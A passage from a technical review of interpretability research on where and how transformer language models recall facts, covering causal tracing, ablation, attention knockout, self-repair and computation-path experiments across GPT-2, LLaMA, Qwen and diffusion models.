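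The design forces the difference between the two curves to shrink to nothing by the last layer, because restoring a higher layer leaves fewer MLPs to freeze. It doesn't determine where the difference shrinks, so it is informative that this happens in the middle of the model instead of near the end. Some of the loss at low layers could also be the damage from false information that Li and Janson call spoofing, because the frozen outputs come from a noised subject and may contradict the clean vector.

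The null result for attention is weaker evidence than it looks, because the subject's other tokens are still noised in these runs. Attention at "le" therefore has only noised versions of "Space" and "Need" to draw on, so freezing it can change little. If attention normally brings in the rest of the name, this test will mostly miss that effect.

From the traces and the freezing test, Meng and colleagues proposed that the recall of a fact has a location in three respects:

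- It happens in the MLPs, not in attention.
- It happens at specific middle layers.
- It happens while the model processes the last subject token.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" hypothesises that each middle MLP takes in an encoding of the subject and outputs memorised properties of it. These outputs add up in the residual stream, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the final token. The paper also conjectures that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well, partly because earlier work had found that changing the order of a transformer's layers has little effect on its behaviour. So even the original hypothesis was about a range of interchangeable layers. The narrower idea that a fact sits in one layer comes more from ROME, the editing method the paper built on this hypothesis, which changes a single MLP.

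### One MLP or ten

Meng and colleagues first restored the output of one MLP at a time, which generally had a negligible effect. They concluded that the decisive information accumulates across layers. All the MLP and attention figures in the table above therefore come from restoring windows of ten layers, from four below the plotted layer to five above it. The 6.6-point effect comes from restoring about ten MLPs together, roughly a fifth of those in the model.

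A wide hump on a windowed plot is also weak evidence about how many layers contribute. If the MLP at layer 17 were solely responsible for the recovery, every window that includes it would recover the same amount, so the plot would show a plateau from layer 12 to layer 21. Here, though, the single-layer results rule out one dominant MLP for the average fact.

The MLPs in the window might each make a small independent contribution, or they might work only together. Zhang and Nanda tested this in GPT-2 XL by restoring single MLP outputs, adding up the effects of neighbouring layers, and comparing the sum with the effect of restoring the same layers at once. If the contributions are independent, the two should be equal. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original experiments, joint restoration peaked at 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 for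 windows of five, and 1.59 for windows of ten. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15.

Some of this excess comes from measuring in probability. Suppose that five MLPs each add 0.4 to the logit of "Seattle" and affect nothing else. Starting from a probability of 0.10, restoring one of them gives 0.142, a gain of 0.042, and five such gains sum to 0.21. Restoring all five adds 2 to the logit and gives a probability of 0.45:

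$$\frac{0.45 - 0.10}{5 \times 0.042} \approx 1.7$$

These five MLPs are perfectly additive in logits, but measuring in probability makes them seem to depend on each other. The size of this distortion depends on how far the probability rises. It can't fully explain the excess Zhang and Nanda found, which was typically at least 20% across their combinations of corruption, measure and window size, because one of their measures was the logit difference.

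They suggest two explanations for the rest. Several MLPs may jointly perform a step that none of them can do alone. Alternatively, restoring a window of layers may keep corrupted information out. If a researcher restores only the MLP output at layer 15, the MLP at layer 16 still receives a mostly corrupted vector and adds a wrong output, which a window covering both layers would replace. If the second explanation is right, the MLPs might not need each other at all in a normal run. They advise starting with single layers and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

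### Noise, swaps and the choice of measure

Swapping the subject makes the early site much less prominent. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of factual prompts with equal numbers of tokens and different answers, and used each prompt both as the clean one and as the corrupted one. GPT-2 XL gave the right answers an average probability of 49.0%, so these were facts it was much surer of. They restored MLP outputs at the last subject token in windows of five. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16. With swapped subjects, the peak hardly stood out by either probability or logit difference. Over all window sizes, the peak under noise was two to five times as high. (Both curves were also high in the first three layers, but they discount this because the first MLP in GPT-2 affects the output on every task.)

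Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise distorts the computation, and they had some evidence of this from name completion. Noise and swaps also remove different information. The Space Needle and the Royal Ontario Museum are both landmarks in large North American cities, so an MLP output that marks the subject as a landmark is nearly the same in both runs, and restoring it after a swap has little effect. Noise destroys this general information as well, and restoring it may raise the probability of "Seattle" along with that of many other cities. On this reading, the high peak under noise partly measures recall of what kind of thing the subject is, while the low peak under swaps measures recall of what distinguishes it from one similar subject. Zhang and Nanda do not call the noise results illusory, and noise does not always exaggerate the peak. For addition and subtraction in another model, GPT-J,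 swapping the numbers gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did.

The comparison between tokens came out differently from the comparison between layers. Under noise, the choice of measure decided whether the last or the middle subject tokens had the larger effect. The table adds Zhang and Nanda's results for swaps, again as the last token's summed effect divided by that of the middle tokens:

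| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |

Swaps flattened the peak across layers but increased the last subject token's lead, whichever measure was used. Experiments in GPT-J confirmed that the choice of measure affects the results. With the recommended combination of swaps and logit difference, the last subject token leads by only about a fifth. This only weakly supports the claim that recall takes place there rather than at the other subject tokens.

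The result also depends on which tokens the researcher corrupts. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the repeated name in the name-completion task, patching found at most one of the three heads that copy the right name. When they instead corrupted the first mention and the right name, five of the six combinations of corruption method and measure found all three. Causal tracing of facts always corrupts the subject, and the relation heads that Chughtai and colleagues described do much the same in the clean and corrupted runs. Restoring these heads could therefore have little effect even if they contribute a lot to the answer.

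### A corruption fitted to do the least harm

Li and Janson's optimal ablation is a third way to corrupt the subject. It replaces the starting vectors of the subject's tokens with a constant vector, trained to bring the restored run as close as possible to the clean one. Li and Janson trained a separate constant for each restored site. They used 60% of a set of facts for GPT-2 XL, which combined prompts from the 2022 work with similar ones from later work, and measured the effects on the remaining 40%. Unlike a noised vector, a constant vector carries no information about the particular subject. On these facts, the average probability of the right answer was 30.6% in the clean run, 12.3% after noise and 8.7% after optimal ablation.

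Their recovered share differs slightly from the one used so far:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{patched}})\big]}{\mathbb{E}[P_{\text{clean}}] - \mathbb{E}[P_{\text{corrupted}}]}$$

The maximum stops a site from earning extra credit on facts where the patched run gives the right answer a higher probability than the clean run did. Here are their results for attention at the final token, restored in windows of five layers:

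| Attention layers at the final token | Noise | Optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Highest window (layers 30–34 under optimal ablation) | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Average of the windows centred on layers 15–23 | 7.0% | 1.7% |

With the cleaner corruption, the strong layers' effects grew and the weak layers' effects almost vanished. Single layers also had visible effects, with attention layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovering more than 8% alone, well above all the others. So here windows had been needed partly because of the noise, which had also hidden how concentrated the effects were.

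The constant is fitted separately for each site, which gives every site the background that suits it best, so the high shares are closer to a best case than an average one. But fitting doesn't raise all scores, since the weak layers still score low.

These numbers locate the late site more precisely, but they don't show whether the MLPs at the early site would also separate into a few strong layers. Li and Janson restored attention at the subject's tokens in windows of nine layers. Noise gave small positive effects from layer 0 to layer 30, while optimal ablation gave large ones only in layers 0–5 and 25–30. Early attention within the subject therefore seems to matter even in GPT-2 XL, where the original experiments had found only a minor role for attention at the last subject token.

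### Other model families

In the original experiments, Meng and colleagues also found similar maps in four other models: two smaller versions of GPT-2, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters and GPT-NeoX with 20 billion. The peak layers differed, and early attention at the last subject token was more prominent in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL. They thought this might be because these two models have fewer layers in which to gather the subject's name.

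Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran noise-based causal tracing on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 100 correctly predicted facts per model. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, restoring early MLPs at the last subject token had the largest effects, consistent with the 2022 results. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model derived from it, restoring early attention at the same token had notably large effects. They conclude that Qwen models recall facts more through attention than through MLPs.

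They support this with Gini coefficients, calculated across layers separately for attention and the MLPs. In the two Qwen-based models, attention's effect was highly concentrated in the fourth layer, while in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B both components' effects were spread more evenly. The coefficients are useful evidence about concentration, but they do not show which component matters more, because attention's coefficient would be near the maximum if all of its effect were in one layer, even if that effect were tiny. The comparison between models is also imperfect because they have between 16 and 48 layers.

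Choe and colleagues also repeated the freezing test, this time on the layers with the most concentrated effects. The table gives the fall in the recovered probability:

| Model | Attention frozen | MLPs frozen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

The MLPs are indispensable in all four models by this test, and attention matters least in the two that supposedly rely on it. Choe and colleagues argue that the test fails to suppress attention because information can reach its destination by other routes. A simpler possibility that fits both experiments is that early attention collects the name from the subject's other tokens, and the MLPs then use it to recall facts. Restoring the attention output would supply the assembled name and recover the answer. Freezing attention would change little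 because the other tokens are noised anyway, while freezing the MLPs would block the next step. Attention and the MLPs would then be successive steps in one process, so it would make little sense to ask which of them does the recalling.

This account cannot be complete, however. Choe and colleagues repeated the restoration on 100 facts whose subjects are a single token, so there was no name to assemble, and restoring early attention still had a stronger effect in the Qwen-based models than in GPT-2 XL. Attention can also transform a token's own vector, and perhaps it does so here. The token right after the subject also became more important in all four models, so some of the processing seems to shift to the relation when the subject is a single token.

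They then set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token. Removing early attention did substantial damage in the two small Qwen-based models, as they had expected, but also in LLaMA-3.2-3B. Results for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen were inconsistent. Their score was the share of the model's top 50 tokens that are related to the subject, so it measures general associations, not whether the model gives the right object.

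The families therefore divide less cleanly than the headline result suggests. In the restoration experiments, early MLPs and early attention both contributed in the Qwen family, and early attention also contributed in GPT-2 Large. The pattern seems to depend on where a model's weights came from, since each DeepSeek model resembled the Qwen or LLaMA model it was derived from. Choe and colleagues compared MLP size, the number and type of attention heads, and vocabulary, but none of these explained the pattern.

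### Models that fill in masked tokens

In an ordinary transformer, the last subject token is the first position with access to the whole name. That alone might explain why recall begins there. Researchers can test this with masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text. Their attention runs in both directions, so every token of "Space Needle" can draw on every other one.

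In June 2026, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared two masked diffusion models with ordinary models of the same size and depth. The researchers paired LLaDA-8B, a model trained from scratch, with LLaMA-3-8B, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B. They appended eight masked tokens to each prompt, added noise to the subject, and measured the probability of the right answer at the first mask. They restored MLP and attention outputs in windows of ten layers.

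All four models had the same two sites: an early one at the last subject token, mainly in the MLPs, and a late one at the answer's position, mainly in attention. LLaDA's result is more informative than Dream's, because Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights and could have inherited the pattern, while LLaDA had neither inherited weights nor one-way attention. In Qwen2.5 and Dream, early attention also made a smaller contribution. This partly agrees with the 2025 comparison, although here the MLPs clearly contributed more.

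The early site was much weaker in the masked diffusion models. The researchers sorted each model's facts into thirds by the clean probability of the right answer, and found these peak recovered shares:

| Model | Lowest third | Middle third | Highest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 73% | 65% | 86% |
| LLaDA-8B | 18% | 17% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 69% | 77% |
| Dream-7B | 34% | 34% | 53% |

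In every model, the peak was highest for the most confident predictions, so a difference in confidence between models could look like a difference in mechanism. To rule this out, the researchers compared facts with nearly equal clean probabilities. LLaDA's peak was still only 18–57% as high as LLaMA's, depending on confidence, and Dream's was 41–72% as high as Qwen's. They conclude that masked diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions.

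That is plausible, but a lower peak doesn't prove it. In a model with two-way attention, the noise spreads to tokens on both sides, and all the corrupted tokens can pass wrong information back to the restored token in later layers, so the same recall mechanism could produce a lower peak. A stronger test would restore increasing numbers of layers and tokens and compare how many each model needs to reach, say, 90% recovery.

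The location does not seem to depend on the method. The researchers also ranked the windows of layers in LLaDA and Dream by two other techniques, one based on gradients and the other on removing MLP outputs. The rank correlations with causal tracing were between 0.90 and 0.98. In three further pairs of models, five of the six had their strongest effect at the last subject token. The exception was DiffuGPT-m, a small masked diffusion model derived from GPT-2 Medium, which had its strongest effect at the first subject token.

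### What remains of the 2022 hypothesis

The distinction between an early site within the subject and a late site at the answer is the finding that has held up best. It appears in models that differ widely in design and size, and the more careful corruption method made the late site clearer. Within the early site, the last subject token usually has the strongest effect, but its lead over the other subject tokens depends on the measure. When the subject is a single token, some of the effect moves to the next token.

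A weaker form of the claim about MLPs still holds. They contribute to the early site in every model family, and freezing them does great damage even in Qwen models. But the original claim overstated the difference between MLPs and attention. It relied partly on a test that could hardly detect attention's role in gathering the name, and later experiments found substantial early attention effects in several models, including GPT-2 XL.

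The evidence for specific middle layers is the weakest. The peak nearly disappears in GPT-2 XL after a swap, and restoring a single MLP output rarely recovers much under noise. The stronger results for MLPs come from restoring windows of ten layers, which cover more than a third of a 28-layer model such as Qwen2.5-7B. With windows this wide, causal tracing can identify a region of the network, but it can't show whether two MLPs in that region account for most of the effect or whether it is spread across all ten.

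## Removing components: what the answer needs, and what takes over

The restoration experiments don't show which sites a model needs in a normal run. Removal experiments from 2023 traced a fairly regular route from the subject to the answer. In other experiments, removing part of this route often left much of the answer intact, so it is hard to tell an unimportant component from one whose loss the rest of the model makes up for.

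### Blocking attention

Only attention moves information between tokens, so a researcher can cut the connection between two tokens and leave everything else in place. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) calls this attention knockout. In each head, a softmax turns a score for every available token into a weight. Attention knockout sets the scores of chosen tokens to $-\infty$, so their weights become exactly zero. The other weights still add up to 1, so the head takes in more from the remaining tokens.

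Geva and colleagues took their prompts from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues had built for their editing experiments. They used 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J, all of which the model completed correctly. Because information can also cross at neighbouring layers, they blocked nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

Blocking the final token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%, which would take "Seattle" from 0.80 to 0.32. Blocking its attention to the other earlier tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35–45%. The relation mattered at earlier layers than the subject did, even in prompts where the subject came first.

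These drops occur partly because blocking attention to the first token of a prompt does a lot of damage in both models, whatever that token is. When the researchers left the first token open, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40% instead of 60%. In GPT-J, a steady drop of about 20% from blocking the relation in layers 5–20 shrank to less than 5%. The two peaks stayed in the same order.

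Geva and colleagues also blocked all of the subject's tokens except one. The prediction usually survived if the last subject token was left unblocked, and typically lost 50–100% of its probability if that token was blocked. This is clearer evidence of the token's importance than the restoration experiments gave, because its lead over the other subject tokens in those experiments depended on the measure. But it only shows where the prompt's final token gets its information. The last subject token may have collected that information from the earlier tokens "Space" and "Need".

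The method can also miss information that reaches the final token indirectly. If the word "in" has already picked up something about the Space Needle, the final token can still get it from there after a researcher has blocked the subject. This might be why even a wide block leaves some of the answer's probability. When the researchers blocked the relation tokens in only one layer of GPT-2 XL, the probability barely changed. They suggest that several layers process the relation.

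The basic result seems to extend beyond ordinary transformers. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) adapted the method to Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, which carry information forward in a running state instead of using ordinary attention. Blocking information from the subject in fairly late intermediate layers again notably lowered the right answer's probability.

### Three stages of recall

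Geva and colleagues combined the blocking results with several other experiments into an account that much later work has adopted:

1. Early MLPs enrich the vector at the last subject token with many attributes of the subject.
2. Information about the relation moves to the final token.
3. Attention heads at the final token extract the requested attribute from the subject's vector.

To measure enrichment, they multiplied the vector at the last subject token by the unembedding, as if it were ready to produce a prediction, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", layer 40 of GPT-2 XL gave tokens such as "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The attributes rate, which is the share of the 50 tokens that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs to zero cut the rate at layer 40 by about 88%,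 while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

The 88% figure calls for some caution. Zeros are far from the normal outputs of many GPT-2 components, so zeroing ten MLPs may have damaged the vector generally. The attributes rate also counts any word associated with the subject, so a drop in the rate does not show that the model lost the requested object. Choe and colleagues later found a larger role for early attention in Qwen models, which suggests that MLPs dominate this stage less in some models than in others.

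To study the extraction stage, Geva and colleagues tested whether an attention layer's output at the final token, taken alone, already ranked the eventual answer first. It did in at least one layer for 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLPs. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the attention figure to 30.2%. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention did not merely copy the top-ranked attribute.

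They also tested whether extraction depends on the enriched vector by giving the later attention layers an early version of the subject's vector. The extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Using early versions of the other tokens' vectors lowered the rate less.

Some of the factual knowledge appears to be in the attention heads. For 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head's weights mapped a token of the subject to the right answer. The method for finding these mappings is approximate, but in GPT-2 XL it found them in 150 different heads. So in this account, most of the computation happens at two token positions, the last subject token and the final token, but it is spread across many MLPs and heads there.

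### How much of a removal the model makes up

Suppose an attention layer at the final token adds 2 to the logit of "Seattle". This is its direct effect, the quantity Chughtai and colleagues measured for many heads. The layer's total effect is how much the logit changes when a researcher removes the layer's output and lets later components respond. (In causal tracing, "total effect" instead means the drop caused by corrupting the subject.) One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because later components also lose an input.

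McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the opposite for most prompts and layers. They studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model on 1,209 CounterFact prompts. At the final token, they replaced the output of each attention layer and each MLP in turn with its outputs from 15 other prompts, then measured how the direct effects of all later layers changed. For example, after they removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more to the answer than it had in the intact run. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

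When a middle layer was removed, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. In the example above, the logit of "Seattle" would fall by about 0.6 instead of 2. The response was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the removed layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the later changes. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so learning to cope with dropout cannot be the cause.

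Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary training text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the removed head's own direct effect. If a head contributed 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. They found self-repair of many later heads in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the right token's logit even rose after the removal.

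This measure doesn't work for early layers. Removing them can do great damage, but they have almost no direct effect because they affect the answer through later components. So neither experiment shows whether the MLPs that enrich the subject have substitutes.

### Backups, released opposition and rescaling

A small drop after a removal does not have to mean that a backup has taken over. McGrath and colleagues explain this with a toy model. Let $u$ be some information in the prompt, $x$ the output of a component that normally passes it on (so $x = u$), and $f$ the response of a later component:

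$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

If $f = -x$, the later component always cancels the earlier one, so the output $y$ is 0 with or without $x$. If instead $f$ is 0 while $x$ is intact and becomes $u$ when $x$ is missing, removing $x$ also leaves the output unchanged, but because the later component has taken over from the earlier one. An experimenter who measures only the output cannot tell these two cases apart.

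Partial cancellation also looks like repair. If an early head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, together they add 0.3. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. By the definition above, self-repair is 0.7, though nothing has replaced the head. McGrath and colleagues found both patterns in Chinchilla. Attention layers that increased their contribution made up more of the response at earlier layers, and by layer 23 almost all of it came from MLPs that lowered the answer's logit less than they had before the removal.

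Rushing and Nanda traced much of the opposition to small numbers of neurons in the last MLP. In Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron alone made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The most helpful neurons differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens where the last MLP repaired most.

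Part of the repair comes from a step that has nothing to do with any particular fact. Before the unembedding, the model divides the final token's vector by a factor $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head often makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller factor $S'$ and all the remaining logits grow:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

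If the logit is 10, the lost direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they treat this as a rough indication. The effect depends on what replaces the head's output. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M mattered most, replacing its output with output from other text shortened the vector 91% of the time, and replacing it with zero always did.

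Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that released opposition is the main explanation for self-repair. They had four models from different families judge whether factual statements were true. In each model, they found one or two neurons responsible for more than half of its preference for the right verdict. Instead of simply removing them, they adjusted the neurons' activations in steps, from the value for the actual statement ($\lambda = 1$) through a neutral midpoint ($\lambda = 0$) to the value for its opposite ($\lambda = -1$). They then measured how much each later unit supported the verdict, and fitted a straight line:

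$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, so the unit supported the verdict more as the original signal weakened. One neuron in Gemma opposed the right verdict by 2.1 in the intact model and supported it by 3.9 after the researchers pushed the upstream signal far enough in the opposite direction. The lines also predicted intermediate steps that the researchers had left out of the fit.

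These results count against a backup that switches on only after a large loss, but they don't rule out one that takes over gradually. A unit that is inactive in the intact model and becomes more active as the signal weakens would also show a straight line with a negative slope. The better evidence for released opposition is that many of the units already opposed the right verdict in the intact model, although some were inactive. The 52 units are not a random sample, because the researchers chose ones whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Judging whether a statement is true may also differ from recalling an object.

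In a decomposition on another task, backups could account for more of the compensation. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed heads that copy the right name in the name-completion task. After they removed the ten strongest from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model compensated for 0.97 logits of the loss. Known suppressing heads contributed 0.32 of this by suppressing less, and all other heads and MLPs contributed 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for rescaling. But the 0.51 is a net change, and may also include components that opposed the right name less after the removal.

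Repair was much weaker in larger models on this task. Gupta and colleagues removed the same direct contribution, 0.5 logits, from each of six Pythia models. The 410-million-parameter model made up slightly more than this, while the 12-billion-parameter model made up only about 0.12 logits. If this pattern holds for facts, removal experiments should be easier to interpret in larger models. The 70% figure from the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model gives some reason for doubt, though those experiments removed whole layers and used a different measure.

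Layers can also partly cancel each other's contributions when no component has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, the two additions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both additions have the same length, the later layer cancels about a fifth of what the earlier one wrote. They also showed by intervention that a layer corrects more when the previous layer contributes more. This complicates the idea that successive layers simply add attributes to a subject. However, they tested ordinary text, not factual prompts specifically, and did not find the pattern in GPT-2.

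A small drop can therefore mean that the component was idle, that other components replaced it, or that other components had been cancelling it all along. Measuring the direct effects before and after the removal helps to distinguish these cases, at least for late components. Rushing and Nanda think removal can still identify the most important components, because a few matter far more than the rest and repair is usually partial. Moderately important components are the most likely to be misjudged.

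### Finding a computation path

The experiments on self-repair concern the final token. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked a similar question about which layers have to process the subject before the model can answer. They define a computation path as a set of layers that is sufficient for the model to answer when applied in order to the subject's representation. A path is minimal if removing any one layer makes it insufficient. Each layer in a path includes both its attention and its MLP, acting at the subject's tokens.

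The experiments used 2,000 CounterFact prompts each for LLaMA 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. Each model answered all of its prompts correctly with a single token. One example prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German".

The first operation, lock, finds where the path can end. The researchers take the subject's representation after layer $l$ and copy it into all higher layers at the subject's tokens:

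$$h_e^{(l+k)} \leftarrow h_e^{(l)} \quad \text{for all } k > 0$$

Here $e$ stands for the subject's tokens. Later layers can no longer change the subject's representation, but they process the rest of the prompt as usual. The end layer is the lowest $l$ at which the model still outputs "German".

The second operation, isolate, tests whether the model can do without some of the layers before that point. It uses a second prompt with a subject of the same type and length but a different answer, such as Bill Gates and "English". The researchers feed the starting vectors for Angela Merkel directly into the first layer of the proposed path, and each path layer's output into the next. At all the layers in between, they insert the activations for Bill Gates, so any information those layers pass to other tokens is about the wrong person. If the model still predicts "German", it can produce the answer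 without the skipped layers processing Merkel's name.

Testing every combination of layers would take too long, so they used a greedy search:

1. Starting from the subject's starting vectors, they find the highest layer they can jump to without losing the right answer.
2. They add this layer to the path, and look for the longest possible jump from its output.
3. They stop when locking the latest output gives the right answer, or when the path reaches the end layer.

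In the example, lock first succeeds at layer 9. A jump from the starting vectors to layer 5 fails because it produces "English". A jump to layer 4 works, and the next jump goes from layer 4 to layer 8. The search for an alternative path works the same way, except that the path can continue past the end layer, up to the top of the model.

### Primary and alternative paths

The search limited by the end layer gives what Hochman and colleagues call the primary path. The lengths below count the embedding (the starting vectors) as one step.

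| Average per path | LLaMA, primary | LLaMA, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End layer | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Path length | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Reported skip size | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

Most facts needed several layers, which is consistent with the negligible effect of restoring single MLPs in GPT-2 XL. At least one layer could be skipped in 33.1% of LLaMA's primary paths and 78.6% of Qwen's. The search found an alternative path for 80.1% of the facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. On average, the alternatives were longer and ended about ten layers later.

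Supplying wrong activations to the skipped layers might have distorted the search, so the researchers also ran a version in which each skipped layer received the representation from the most recent path layer. The primary paths hardly changed, averaging 5.88 layers in LLaMA and 7.92 in Qwen. The alternative paths also had similar lengths, but now ended on average at layer 17.73 in LLaMA and 20.87 in Qwen. The number of layers a path needs therefore looks fairly robust, but where the alternative paths end depends partly on the method.

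They then tested whether the representation at the end of a path is enough for the answer, with four interventions:

- **Knockout** runs the path, then overwrites the subject's representation with that of the other subject.
- **Downstream injection** puts the path's final representation into all later layers, and the other subject's activations into all earlier ones.
- **Path plus continuation** puts the final representation into the path's own layers and all later layers, and leaves only the skipped layers with the other subject.
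- **Global broadcast** puts the final representation into every layer.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model failed to produce the right answer.

| Intervention | LLaMA, primary | Qwen, primary | LLaMA, alternative | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 99.50 | 99.40 | 94.95 | 94.35 |
| Downstream injection | 44.50 | 56.05 | 76.60 | 76.85 |
| Path plus continuation | 34.45 | 53.20 | 48.25 | 64.55 |
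| Global broadcast | 37.00 | 62.65 | 61.95 | 78.65 |

The knockout results suggest that the final token depends on the subject's representation after the end of the path, as the three-stage account predicts. They don't show how strong this dependence is, because the replacement also supplies a competing answer.

Injecting only the final representation failed for about half of the primary paths. Hochman and colleagues conclude that the path often works as a unit, with earlier representations also contributing to the answer. Some injections may instead have failed because the earlier layers were passing on information about the wrong subject. But global broadcast, which removes that information, still failed for 37% of LLaMA's primary paths and 63% of Qwen's. Global broadcast is also an imperfect test, because it gives early layers a representation they would normally never receive.

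A further test supports their interpretation. The researchers gave path layers wrong inputs but restored their correct outputs at the subject's tokens, so that these layers could no longer pass the right information to other tokens. At least one layer had to pass on this information in 50.1% of LLaMA's primary paths, 63.8% of Qwen's, and more than 80% of the alternative paths in each model. Even layer 0 had to do so in about 15% of all paths, which surprised the researchers because the model can hardly have retrieved the fact by then. Perhaps some of the recall happens at the later tokens and requires part of the name itself.

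Finally, they joined the beginning of a primary path to the end of the corresponding alternative path. At least one such hybrid worked for 35.4% of the prompts in LLaMA and 32.8% in Qwen. So different sequences of layers can sometimes do the same job, and more paths work than the two searches found.

### Several routes, or one early band

Hochman and colleagues conclude that factual knowledge is highly redundant and distributed across many layers. They suggest that this could explain why the best place to edit a fact often differs from where tracing finds it. Their results make it unlikely that one layer retrieves a typical fact, but they show less clearly how widely recall is spread.

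In LLaMA, 66.9% of the primary paths skip no layers. If layer numbering starts at 0, the average primary path ends at layer 4.61 and has 5.61 layers available. It uses 4.91 of them, not counting the embedding, so it skips 0.70, which matches the reported skip size. By this calculation, the average primary path uses 88% of the layers up to its end in LLaMA and 78% in Qwen. An unbroken run of about five layers at the bottom of a 32-layer model could reasonably be called a compact early band. "Non-contiguous" in the title describes Qwen and the alternative paths better than it describes LLaMA's primary paths.

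A layer's place on a path also does not show that the layer stores part of the fact. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that it may only prepare the representation for a later layer. The lowest layers do much general work, such as combining the pieces of a name, and the model might need them for any question about the subject. Geva and colleagues found that the first layer of GPT-2 XL already made a large difference to extraction, even at tokens outside the subject. Running the same search on a task that needs the subject's name but no stored fact, such as repeating the name, would show how much of a path is specific to recall.

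An early end layer also doesn't mean that the subject's representation already contains "German". Lock freezes only the subject's tokens, while the relation tokens and the final token still pass through all their layers. The representation might do little more than identify Merkel, with later heads and MLPs supplying her language. Hochman and colleagues looked for the subject's name by copying the representation into a prompt designed to make the model describe it. They recovered the full name somewhere along only 12.9% of the primary paths in LLaMA and 9.1% in Qwen. This is some evidence against the idea that the representation identifies the subject, but a model could use an identity that this technique fails to decode.

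The alternative paths need not be separate backups either, because the 80.1% includes every path that differs from the primary one, even if the two share layers. Many paths could also arise simply because the layers' contributions add up. Suppose six layers each add 1 to the score of "German", and the model answers "German" when the score reaches 4. Any four layers then form a minimal path, which makes 15 paths, and parts of different paths can be recombined. Yet all six layers contribute in an ordinary run, and none is a spare copy of another. Real layers are less interchangeable than this, since about two thirds of the prompts had no working hybrid. Still, several minimal paths are weaker evidence of redundancy than two sites that are each enough alone.

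The greedy search can miss valid paths, so Hochman and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on redundancy. It can also miss shorter paths, because the longest first jump may lead to a layer from which only small steps are possible. The average path lengths may therefore overstate the smallest number of layers needed.

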